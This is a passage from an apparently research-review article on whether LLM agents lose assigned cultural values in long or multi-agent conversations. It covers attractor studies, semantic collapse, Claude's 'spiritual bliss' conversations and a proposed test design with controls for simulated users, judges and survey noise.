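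Exposure had a much larger effect in Fadel and colleagues' experiment than in Xu and colleagues'. Fadel and colleagues' groups ended with about 65% less variance than the solo agents. The 1.27-point fall in Xu and colleagues' experiment is equivalent to a loss of about 9% in variance, which is based on squared distances. Fadel and colleagues used smaller models and twice as many rounds, but their agents also read one another's reasons, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents saw only the chosen options. Reasons may be more persuasive than the chosen options alone, although neither experiment tested this.

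Prompting slowed the loss of variance but did not stop it. The best of three remedies hid the agents' names, merged near-identical arguments and accepted a change of opinion only if the agent made it regardless of which side's arguments came first. This remedy preserved more variance than the ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 runs, but variance still fell by at least half in 91 of the 108.

### Rounds without a conversation

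The repeated survey also lacks most features of a conversation. Each prompt contained one question and four answers from the previous round. It did not include the agent's own earlier answer, any reasons or a history of previous rounds, so the prompt in the fifth round was no longer than the one in the first round of exposure. The experiment therefore shows the effect of repeated exposure but cannot show whether an assigned culture fades as the context grows.

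Ordinary users don't see each other's conversations either. If a chatbot's replies to an Indonesian and a Nigerian about their families converge, it is not because one conversation influenced the other. Variety within a group can also change differently from variety between groups. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had agents develop research proposals together. Ideas within a discussion became more varied over its rounds, even though separate discussions tended to produce similar proposals.

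Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) ran an earlier experiment that was closer to dialogue, reported in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave GPT-3.5 agents national personas and had groups of five debate questions about international relations. Each agent also answered privately before and after the debate. An agent that initially disagreed with the other four changed its private answer 53% of the time, but only about half of those changes were to the group's final position. Even when all five had initially agreed, 29% of answers changed. Overall, 16% of the private answers after a debate matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything anyone had said.

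### Agreement on whose values?

None of Xu and colleagues' five agents was American, and New Zealand was the only one of their countries that the WVS map places in its English-speaking group. If all five agents moved toward their shared average, diversity would fall but the average would stay the same, so the agents would become more alike without being pulled toward one culture. If the New Zealand agent stayed put and the others moved toward it, that would suggest such a pull. The published diversity and alignment scores cannot distinguish these cases, but the agents' individual answers could.

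Agents sometimes move to one side instead of compromising. In 53 of Fadel and colleagues' 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, although the two sides had started equal. Their variance measure does not record which side that was.

Some evidence suggests that debates between models drift toward American positions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B on survey data from eight countries. When the American and Thai versions debated disputed topics, their final positions were closer to the American starting point. The researchers plotted this result for only one pair of countries, so it is unclear whether a debate between the Thai version and, say, the Russian one would also end closer to the Russian position. A structured negotiation that rewarded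 agents both for keeping their principles and for making acceptable proposals produced more balanced agreements than debate did.

Interaction can also benefit less represented cultures. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports that debates between two different models improved average accuracy on cultural questions, particularly for African-Islamic countries, Orthodox Europe, and West and South Asia. The debates averaged a parity score of 0.972, where 1 means other cultural groups do as well as the English-speaking one. The model that served as judge scored 0.964 by itself, so the gain in parity was small.

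### Mixing different models

Users may have different models, so Xu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each of the five agents could run on any of the 18 models, which gives $18^5$, or about 1.89 million, combinations. The most diverse combination scored about 37.8, which is 1.65 points above the best single-model group but still more than six points below the human reference. Another combination improved on a comparable single-model group by 3.18 points in diversity and 1.21 in alignment.

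These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The 1.89 million combinations include the 18 single-model groups, so the best combination could not have scored lower than the best of those groups. The highest of so many scores is also likely to be high partly by chance. Different models would also disagree somewhat if they all represented the same country, and the diversity score counts that disagreement as cultural. Having five different models all represent China would show how much of the gain comes from differences between models.

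Mixed groups may keep their differences for longer. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that groups of five different models reached consensus more slowly than groups built from a single model, and that the different models influenced one another unequally. Huang, Zhao and colleagues, in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, found that agents' values were more stable in communities with more varied values. Xu and colleagues ran their repeated rounds only with single-model groups, so they did not test whether the extra diversity of a mixed group would last after agents saw each other's answers.

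## Models talking to models for hundreds of rounds

Xu and colleagues' agents exchanged answers for only five rounds, and every prompt contained a specific question. In other experiments, models respond to one another's text for up to 1,000 rounds with no human to change the subject. If conversation pulls models toward a dominant culture, the effect should be clearest in these experiments.

Researchers often call the state where such exchanges end up an *attractor*, a mathematical term for a state that a process approaches from many starting points and then stays near. A marble released anywhere in a bowl, for example, settles at the bottom. The worry about culture is that long conversations have an attractor close to one country's values.

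### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave attractors a measurable definition. They adapted the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. They gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran six models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 20 starting texts and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They use "culture" in the term "cultural attractors" to mean any information that passes from one individual to another, not the values of a nation.

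For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score $x_{50}$ from its starting score $x_0$:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads toward one fixed score. The attractor's position and strength are

$$\text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s} \qquad\qquad \text{strength} = 1-s$$

Suppose the texts give family advice, scored on the earlier scale from 0 (family obligation) to 10 (personal autonomy), and the fitted line is $x_{50} = 4.2 + 0.3x_0$. The position is $4.2/0.7 = 6$ and the strength is 0.7, so each run of 50 steps removes 70% of a text's distance from 6. The four texts below start at the invented averages for four countries.

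| Starting text | Start | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 1 | 4.5 | 5.55 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 5.1 | 5.73 |
| Brazilian | 5 | 5.7 | 5.91 |
| American | 8 | 6.6 | 6.18 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores falls from 7 to 2.1 and then to 0.63. The American text loses its distinctive features as the others do, so an attractor can erase the differences between cultures without matching any one of them.

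Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest when models were told to continue the text and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell close to zero. For other properties, the attractor's position depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Comparing models after a single step could also be misleading. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

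Attractor strength measures how little the final texts depend on where they started, not how closely they agree with each other. With both Llama 3 models, positivity split into two clusters. If half of all texts ended at 2 and half at 10 regardless of where they began, the formula would give a full-strength attractor at 6, even though no text ended there.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

In the telephone game, each copy of the model saw only the latest text. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied a setup closer to conversation. Three copies of a model talked without a task or topic in an imaginary space "with no constraints or rules". Each copy's prompt included recent messages and a selection of older ones. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each for 1,000 rounds.

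To compare meanings, they used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar lists. If $e_1$ is the embedding of the first ten rounds and $e_t$ that of a later block of ten, the distance between them is

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1)$$

This *cosine distance* is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged 0.192, an angle of about 36 degrees. The conversations moved a short way from where they began, then levelled off, with no clear trend in the second half.

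Meanwhile, the vocabulary kept growing. By round 500, the average conversation contained 3,572 different words. Any text gains new words as it gets longer, and drawing words at random with the same frequencies would have produced 3,382. But in the last 200 rounds, new words still appeared about twice as often as they would have with random drawing. Kong and colleagues call this combination of new words and limited new meaning *semantic collapse*.

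Distance from the start of a conversation cannot show whether its range shrank, which is what "collapse" implies. A conversation could stay equally far from its first ten rounds while covering as many subjects as ever. Two measures that do not depend on the starting point both show a loss of range, but they differ greatly on its size. The Vendi score, which rises with the variety of the passages in a sample, fell by only about 3% between the first and last thirds of the conversations (from 0.716 to 0.696). The effective number of topics in each ten-round block, estimated with a statistical model that sorts text into topics by its words, fell more, from 2.4 to 1.6.

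Staying near the start also differs from moving to a common end. In the telephone-game formula, texts that stay exactly where they began give $s = 1$ and an attractor strength of 0. Kong and colleagues' conversations all began with the same topic-free prompt, so their first ten rounds may already have been close to wherever the model goes without a given subject. A small distance from the start is therefore compatible with either a strong attractor or none, and only conversations with different starting points could distinguish these possibilities. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly similar to one another, but their shared starting point could explain that.

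### The comparison with people

A distance of 0.192 is hard to interpret without human text for comparison, especially because embeddings of long blocks average over a lot of text. Kong and colleagues therefore took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared people's replies with discussions among three copies of the same model, repeating this for four models. Every discussion was 20,000 tokens long. The last column of the table shows how many completely different passages, out of 20, would give the same average Vendi score.

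| Discussion | Average distance from first passage | Effective number of different passages out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.507 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.434 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.407 | 4.9 |
| Phi-4 | 0.346 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.282 | 3.6 |

The distances are larger than 0.192 partly because the passages were shorter. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, had the least varied discussions.

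A Reddit thread has many more than three contributors, and they have led different lives. When the researchers adjusted for the number of contributors, the human advantage in distance fell slightly, from 0.140 to 0.126, and the advantage in Vendi score fell from 0.313 to 0.225. The adjustment is rough because it relies on only six threads.

Most of the models' shortfall relative to people was there from the start, as with the simulated society's personas. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, not matched by topic, the second human message was already 0.690 away from the first, compared with 0.283 for the models. By the 92nd message, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458. The models' distance had grown more than people's, shrinking the gap from 0.41 to 0.29. Differences in message length explain only part of the gap.

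Part of the gap between people and models developed later in the discussions. In the six matched discussions, the Vendi score rose by 0.025 between the early and late passages among people and fell by 0.015 among the models. This difference of 0.040 is the part that concerns drift, and it is small compared with the overall gap of 0.313.

### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of remedy, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. For some, they changed the settings or the prompt. They varied the randomness of word choice, allowed longer messages, removed the long-term memory, selected more varied memories and penalised repetition. They also told models to find new subjects and gave the three copies different characters, some with the biographies of the economist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo.

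Other remedies changed the system itself. The researchers mixed three different models, used versions with weaker safety training, varied the number of participants and ran the conversations on other software. They also steered a model's activations away from agreeableness, trained a model with rewards for variety and injected random disturbances every 30 rounds.

None of these changes reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary about 36 times larger, but its distance from the first ten rounds fell from 0.15 to 0.02 because the replies had become a jumble of word fragments and foreign scripts. Training for variety pushed separate conversations apart, but each one settled into its own repetitive nonsense. The trained model also moved far from its opening rounds, but nearly all of that movement came early, since the gain was no longer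 statistically significant when the researchers measured from rounds 11–20 instead.

The experiments could easily have missed modest improvements, because most conditions had only three runs per model and the researchers corrected for many comparisons. None of the remedies asked the models to represent a nationality. Giving models the roles of three scholars with different methods is a weak substitute for having them act as Indonesian, Nigerian and Brazilian advisers.

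A single model talking only to itself showed the same early movement followed by a plateau, so the levelling off does not require models to influence one another. Reducing agreeableness made no difference, although the researchers tried this only on Llama 3 8B. They think a model reinforces whatever already dominates the transcript. When they replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B, the components that copy earlier sequences became slightly more active in later rounds, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. This reinforcement would be a large-scale version of the anchoring effect of a model's earlier replies. The models' weights never changed, so it requires no retraining.

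This loss of range happens within each conversation and is not a narrowing of the differences between cultures. A chatbot could keep returning to family honour with one user and to personal freedom with another without the two conversations becoming more alike.

### Different models, different destinations

Kong and colleagues also looked for cultural drift. They used pairs of opposite words to define directions in the embedding space, such as one from individualism to collectivism, and compared the first 30 rounds with the last 30. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward collectivism, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved toward individualism. On the directions for hierarchy and for competition, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini moved opposite ways, and the other two models showed no reliable change. All four models came to ask more questions and make fewer assertions, but this shared change was in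 conversational style rather than culture.

These directions are inferred from vocabulary, so a passage that discusses duty to the group may score as collectivist even if it criticises that duty. Still, if the models were all drifting toward one Western culture, all four should have moved toward individualism, but two moved toward collectivism. The models also remained distinguishable. A classifier trained on shorter conversations to tell five models apart gave the correct model an average probability of 72–99% over 1,000 rounds, compared with 20% for guessing.

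*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found model-specific end points in much shorter exchanges. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one for and one against. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were different models. The researchers subtracted each topic's average embedding so that debates on different topics could be compared.

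When models debated copies of themselves, their messages started in a shared region and gradually moved into separate regions for each model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and when the researchers repeated the debates in selected settings, the models returned to similar regions. These checks are more persuasive than the published separation scores. Each score divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages. A score above 1 is meant to indicate separation, but every score exceeds 1 because the average distance already includes that spread. Two equally spread groups that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the published scores are below 2.

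Debates between different models show how far each one moves toward the other's position. Suppose model A ends at position 0 when it debates itself, and model B ends at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 2 and B at 5. A has moved 20% of the way toward B's usual end point, B has moved 50% of the way toward A's, and the distance between them has shrunk by 70%. Across the 17 pairs tested, the distance shrank by 23.6% on average. It shrank most, by 68.0%, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

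Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27% of the way toward its partners' end points, the least of any model. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 67%, but its only published pairing is with GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model. Some of the convergence probably comes from the set-up, since two models in the same debate discuss the same points, while their solo end points come from separate debates. But Claude Haiku's partners also became more like it in behaviour. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than they had when debating their own copies.

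The models' opinions did not converge on a common position. With no side to defend, Grok 4.1 ended up supporting the statements, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutrality, but Grok's position stayed strong. Ko and Geiping did not connect these positions to the views of any population, so the results do not show which cultures, if any, the positions resemble.

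### Claude's conversations with itself

The best-known attractor is the one Anthropic named "spiritual bliss". In 2025, the company connected two copies of Claude Opus 4, told them they could do as they liked, and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The copies soon began discussing their own consciousness, and the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations ended with talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or silence. Anthropic reported that nobody had trained the model to do this.

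This resembles directional pull, but not back toward the survey defaults near Finland, as might be expected. Anthropic describes the themes as related to Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, although without supernatural beings. These themes are not enough to show that Claude had adopted an Asian culture. Gratitude, stillness and oneness are also common in English-language writing on meditation, and a model may sign off with "Namaste" without changing its views on other matters, such as what children owe their parents.

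In 2026, Anthropic ran 200 similar conversations for each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations but in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended up exchanging single emoji, while 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking. Because an attractor can disappear between versions of a model, findings about one version may not apply to the next.

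However, the bliss state is not unique to Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had models from six companies talk to themselves for 60 messages, and several models reached it. Different companies' models may drift toward some partly similar states, perhaps because the companies train on similar text. The researchers also gave the models two psychological surveys on beliefs such as whether the world is safe and whether human nature is good, and the conversations consistently shifted their answers.

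It therefore comes closest, of the studies here, to testing values directly. It also found that before any conversation, with no system prompt, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese models, endorsed collectivism. This matches Barkin's impression of a Chinese slant in those two families, and it means that models that reach the same end state may have started from different cultural positions. If they all came to favor cosmic unity, that would not show that they now agree about collectivism.

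### From a closed loop to a real user

Embeddings have the same limitation. Suppose one reply suggests asking an older uncle to mediate a quarrel and another suggests setting firm boundaries with him. Their embeddings may be close because both replies concern the same uncle and quarrel, even though their values conflict. Kong and colleagues compared their embedding distances with ratings that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave to 200 pairs of passages. Distance correlated negatively with similarity of meaning (−0.86 and −0.72), but also with overlap in topic (−0.75 and −0.73). The ratings did not cover values separately. Similar embeddings over a thousand rounds are therefore good evidence that the content is repetitive, but not that the models agree culturally.

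A human user may also break the loop. Someone with a family dispute brings facts that the model could not have generated, objects to bad suggestions and returns to the problem when the conversation wanders. Two findings suggest that this should help. Tighter instructions weakened attraction in the telephone game, and copies of Claude Opus 4 that could end their conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase began. But even with a specific task or role, Claude Opus 4 still reached the bliss state within 50 turns about 13% of the time in automated safety tests.

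Random interruptions were not enough to keep GPT-4-mini's conversations varied. A user's messages, however, usually build on the model's last reply, and they could either correct the model's habits or reinforce them. A user who starts to repeat the model's phrases about boundaries and self-care would add more of the same text to the conversation, much as another copy of the model would.

The results also matter for the experiments with simulated users. When Gemma plays a person with a career dilemma, both speakers are language models, each with its own habits and its own ability to influence the other. If a model drifts in such an experiment, the drift may be partly due to the pairing, and the same model could drift in a different direction with a different simulated user.

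## How to measure the effect across dialogue length

A direct test for this drift would assign a model several cultures in turn, run the same long conversation with each, and measure at fixed points how much the answers still differ between cultures and which way they have moved. Existing experiments each cover part of this. Liscio and colleagues tracked values turn by turn but assigned no cultures, while Xu and colleagues compared cultures but ran no conversation. Atif and colleagues used both assigned cultures and conversations, but their first rating already covered about 19 turns.

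### Matched conversations

In a minimal version of the test, a model advises families in Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Japan and Germany. A sixth set of conversations mentions no culture, to show the model's default. Every family brings the same problems, such as an adult daughter who wants to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes.

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to build matched tasks. The researchers wrote 420 templates that mention no culture, on subjects such as money, health and ritual, and filled them with local details for users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father negotiates with a hotel over space for a tea ceremony on the morning of his child's wedding. Such details make a conversation realistic, but they also make the tasks less alike, because a German wedding has no tea ceremony. A test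 of narrowing would work better if it changed only the names and places and kept the same dilemma.

The user's messages could follow a fixed script, so that every culture gets identical ones, but a script ignores whatever the adviser has just said. Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, had a model write each user message in response to the previous reply. A model judge gave these conversations average scores of 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 for an older benchmark with scripted messages. (Some of those scripts were deliberately hostile, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of scripting.)

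As a compromise, Tan and colleagues' method fixes the order of the simulated user's three to five goals but not the wording of its messages. A 50-turn version would need a longer list of goals, with the same facts and objections for every family. The first message should be identical in every repetition, as it was in Liscio and colleagues' experiment.

Running each of the eight problems ten times gives 80 conversations per culture. Six conditions, each with 80 conversations of 50 turns, produce 24,000 replies. That is fewer than the 28,500 in Liscio and colleagues' experiment, so the basic test is affordable.

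### Questions put to a copy

Turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 are reasonable points at which to measure drift. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports consistency at similar intervals, after 10, 20, 40 and 60 messages. Turn 50 is useful because some earlier experiments ended while the drift was still growing.

Asking survey questions in the middle of a conversation would change it. A question about obedience to parents could remind the model of its assigned culture, and its answer would become another statement to stay consistent with. *SPASM* solved this problem by asking the questions in a copy of the conversation. Before a chosen turn, the model received its persona and the whole conversation so far, followed by a probe question. The study kept the answer for analysis but left it out of the real conversation.

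Their three probes covered the values that guide the persona's decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They also asked the model these questions before the conversation began, to get baseline answers. Their drift score is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the baseline answer and the later one, the same measure Kong and colleagues used.

The procedure suits a test of culture well, but the score does not, because it doesn't measure the direction of drift. An Indonesian adviser that moved toward German values could get the same score as one that moved toward Japanese values. The score also cannot fall below zero, so random variation between answers adds to it. The researchers limited that variation by turning off randomness in the model's word choice.

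A cultural test could use the same copies of the conversation but ask different questions. One set would be multiple-choice items from the WVS, each asked in its own copy so that no answer affects the next. Another would be a new dilemma that the conversation has not touched, such as a cousin who wants to marry someone the family dislikes, with a judge to score the advice. The new dilemma matters because ordinary replies at turns 1 and 20 respond to different messages, so the advice at turn 20 may give more weight to personal autonomy because the user asked about something more personal.

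Researchers should still score the ordinary replies, since those are what users read. If only the survey answers moved, nobody's advice would have changed.

### Three patterns

Suppose the default scores 0, and higher scores mean more weight on family obligation. Five cultures start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The average gap in the table is the average difference in score over all ten pairs of cultures. This measure is similar to Xu and colleagues' diversity score but simpler.

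| At turn 20 | Positions | Average position | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Every culture moves halfway to the default | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Every culture moves halfway to the group average | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Every culture moves down by 0.3 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Only movement toward the default matches the concern, because it lowers both the average position and the gap. A study has to report both numbers to distinguish it from a uniform shift, which changes only the average position, and from convergence on the group average, which changes only the gap.

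Perez and colleagues fitted a line to their telephone-game texts, and the same method distinguishes all three changes. When the line is fitted to the cultures' positions at turns 1 and 20, its slope is 0.5 for both kinds of convergence, but the attractor is at 0 for movement toward the default and at 0.6 for movement toward the group average. The uniform shift has a slope of 1 and no attractor.

A position of 0 does not identify a culture, so researchers would also need to place real survey respondents on each of several scales.

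### Lapses that come and go

Five measurements can miss changes that happen between them. In Liscio and colleagues' experiment, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B's values reversed direction at around turn 4. Hida and colleagues' work on social bias shows how irregular such changes can be. They started from 240 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional", and had a simulated user raise each subject without stating the stereotype. A judge then marked every reply from six models as biased or not.

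Over ten turns, the share of biased replies rose and fell without a consistent trend. Bias came back after an unbiased reply in 4.6–10.0% of all conversations, depending on the model. An adviser might similarly overlook the parents at turn 10 and remember them at turn 12, so checking only one of those turns would be misleading. This is a reason to score every ordinary reply and reserve the probes for the five fixed points. In *CulSTAR*, Zheng and colleagues track cultural requirements over 20 turns and count both violations and recoveries.

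Hida and colleagues also found that another 7.9–11.3% of conversations had their first biased reply between turns 6 and 10. This late emergence, as they call it, shows that a five-turn test would miss some failures, but not that models become more biased as a conversation goes on. With Gemma3-12B, 16% or 24% of conversations had contained a biased reply by turn 5, depending on how the researchers instructed the simulated user. If the chance of bias were the same at every turn and in every conversation, another 14% or 18% of conversations would have had their first biased reply in the next five turns, but only 9.6% did.

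Counting how many conversations have lapsed at least once would mislead a study of culture in the same way. That count can only rise as conversations go on, even if a lapse is no more likely at turn 50 than at turn 2. The share of replies that lapse at each turn measures drift better. Hida and colleagues did not repeat their whole experiment, so some of the ups and downs they observed may be due to chance, though the ten repetitions of each problem would help to average these out.

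### Controls

To test whether length alone causes drift, researchers can replace the conversation with neutral text of the same length, as *ContextEcho* did with meaningless filler, and then ask the same probes. The filler should have the same number of turns, because Li and colleagues saw attention to the system prompt drop when a new turn began. If the cultures converge just as much after filler, the family's conversation did not cause the convergence. A third set of conversations, about spreadsheets for example, would show whether any ordinary exchange has this effect or only a personal one. The case of the agent named Paul showed that researchers also have to check, in every version, that the software keeps sending the cultural instruction.

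Researchers also need to measure the default again at each length. Liscio and colleagues found that values changed over ten turns even when neither side promoted any. In the last row of the table, all five cultures fall by 0.3. If the default also falls, from 0 to −0.3, the cultures are as far from it as they were at the start, so the conversation has changed the model's advice in general without weakening the effect of the assigned cultures. Researchers who measured the default only at turn 1 would wrongly report a pull toward it. They still need a fixed reference, such as human survey answers, because comparing cultures only with the current default would miss a shift toward American values in the advice every user gets.

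Repeated sampling at turn 1 helps avoid mistaking regression to the mean for drift. A culture that scores unusually high at turn 1 does so partly by chance, so its later score tends to be closer to the average. Suppose nothing changes over 20 turns, but scores for the same culture vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one conversation per culture, the fitted slope would typically be about 0.5, as if half of the differences between cultures had disappeared. With 80 conversations per culture, the slope would be about 0.99.

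The same 80 conversations determine how small a change the test can detect. If the scores at the two turns vary independently, the standard error of the change in one culture's average is

$$0.3\times\sqrt{2/80}\approx 0.05$$

so the test could detect a shift of about 0.1. A flat result at turn 50 would then be real evidence against the concern, at least for that model and those tasks, because it would rule out all but small movements. With five conversations per culture, the standard error would be 0.19, and a flat result would mean very little.

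### Conversations that began well

A study of retention should analyse only the conversations that began faithfully, but choosing them creates a bias of its own.

Measuring drift only in conversations that pass a test of cultural fidelity at turn 1 can show a decline where there is none. If every reply in 100 conversations has an independent 70% chance of passing, at turn 1 and at turn 20 alike, about 70 conversations pass at turn 1, and about 49 of those pass again at turn 20. The model seems to have lost the culture in 30% of the conversations that began faithfully, although its behaviour has not changed. About 21 of the 30 conversations that failed at turn 1 pass at turn 20, but these are left out of a study that discards early failures.

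Researchers can solve most of this problem by running two sets of probes at turn 1, using the first to choose conversations and the second as the baseline for measuring change. In the example, the chosen conversations would pass the second set 70% of the time, the same as at turn 20, so the false loss would disappear. Researchers should also report results for all 100 conversations, because the chosen ones will overrepresent cultures the model portrays well. Otherwise, a model that can portray only Germans might get an excellent retention score.

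### Users who repeat themselves

Some users mention their culture once and others keep returning to it, so the test needs both. In one version, the daughter's father says in his first message that the family is Indonesian, then talks only about the job and the money. In the other, he mentions the village, the uncles or the neighbours' opinions every few turns. If the model's answers for different cultures converge only in the first version, the model has stopped using information that a reminder restores, but if they converge in both, reminders are not enough to prevent the drift.

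Simulated users make this comparison harder to run because they tend to repeat themselves without being told to. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users and scored them from 1 to 10 on how much they parroted their own descriptions. Real users averaged 1.36 and simulated users 3.62. For how much they agreed with and praised the assistant's messages, the averages were 1.18 and 3.41. A simulated Indonesian who keeps mentioning that he is Indonesian would hide drift that real users experience. One who praises every suggestion could produce drift that real users would have stopped by objecting. The researchers should therefore count the cultural reminders in each conversation rather than assume that the simulated users followed their instructions.

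The simulated users may also grow alike. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators against English-language ChatGPT conversations about coding and writing. They had a model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. The difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most realistic simulators, was 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing, compared with 0.028 and 0.020 between two groups of real users. Most simulators also behaved much like one another. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated users as too wordy and uniformly polite compared with real customers.

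If one model plays the Indonesian, Nigerian and Brazilian fathers, and all three sound like the same polite, wordy person by turn 20, the adviser's replies will probably converge too. This would look like narrowing by the adviser, but the simulated users would have caused it. A simple safeguard is to score the users' messages on the same scale as the adviser's and check whether the users converged first. Another is to repeat the test with a second, dissimilar simulator. Mehri and colleagues found that combining simulators with complementary habits came closer to real behaviour than either one alone.

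A simulated user can start acting as a second adviser. In *SPASM*, human annotators found that at least one speaker had taken on its partner's role in 9–82% of conversations under ordinary conditions, depending on which models were talking. When the researchers relabelled the history so that each model could tell its own messages from its partner's, the annotators found no such cases. Part of the drift in conversations between models may therefore come from how the software formats the message history.

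### Judges with a culture of their own

A judge's bias toward American advice is less of a problem when measuring drift than in single-question tests. If the judge scores every reply 0.2 too low, the error cancels out when researchers subtract the turn 1 score from the turn 20 score. A judge that is more accurate for some cultures than for others is a bigger problem.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared the scores that five model judges and people from five African communities gave to AI-generated stories. Each judge's scores correlated with the community's at 0.82–0.89 for the Luo and 0.67–0.80 for the Hausa, but no judge's correlation was statistically significant for the AmaXhosa. A judge that cannot tell good Xhosa advice from bad might give it much the same score at every turn, so researchers would record perfect retention even if the advice had become worse.

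Judges can also lean toward one culture. In *Jury Duty* (2026), models' average rating of culturally ambiguous images was in line with that of American raters. If a judge treats generic American advice as simply good advice, it may not flag the change when an Indonesian adviser starts giving it.

As an easy precaution, the judge can score one reply at a time, in random order, without knowing the turn or the assigned culture. This judge would measure the direction of drift. A second judge, measuring fidelity to the assigned culture, could have full information, as in *CultureConverse*, where the judge sees the cultural taboos and success criteria that the adviser has to infer.

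People from each culture also need to check a sample of scores from every checkpoint, because a judge's accuracy can change with the material. In *SPASM*, where echoing was common, human annotators agreed with 97% of the judge's positive verdicts. After the relabelling, the same kind of judge still flagged up to 24% of conversations, and the annotators rejected all of those verdicts. A judge that passes its check at turn 1 could therefore report false drift or miss real drift at turn 50. *JuICE* (2026) offers a more detailed check, in which human annotators mark the cultural errors in long replies and the researchers test whether judges find them.

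### Unstable survey answers

Survey questions need no judge, but the answers may depend on wording more than on culture. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put Tao and colleagues' ten survey questions to 12 models with 30 different system prompts. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

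Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation across ten answers by the model to the same prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

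The 42% of questions can still be useful for studying drift. The denominator measures differences between models, whereas a study of drift compares a model's answers with its own earlier ones. Keeping the wording identical at every checkpoint removes much of the variation between prompts, and repeated sampling reduces the rest.

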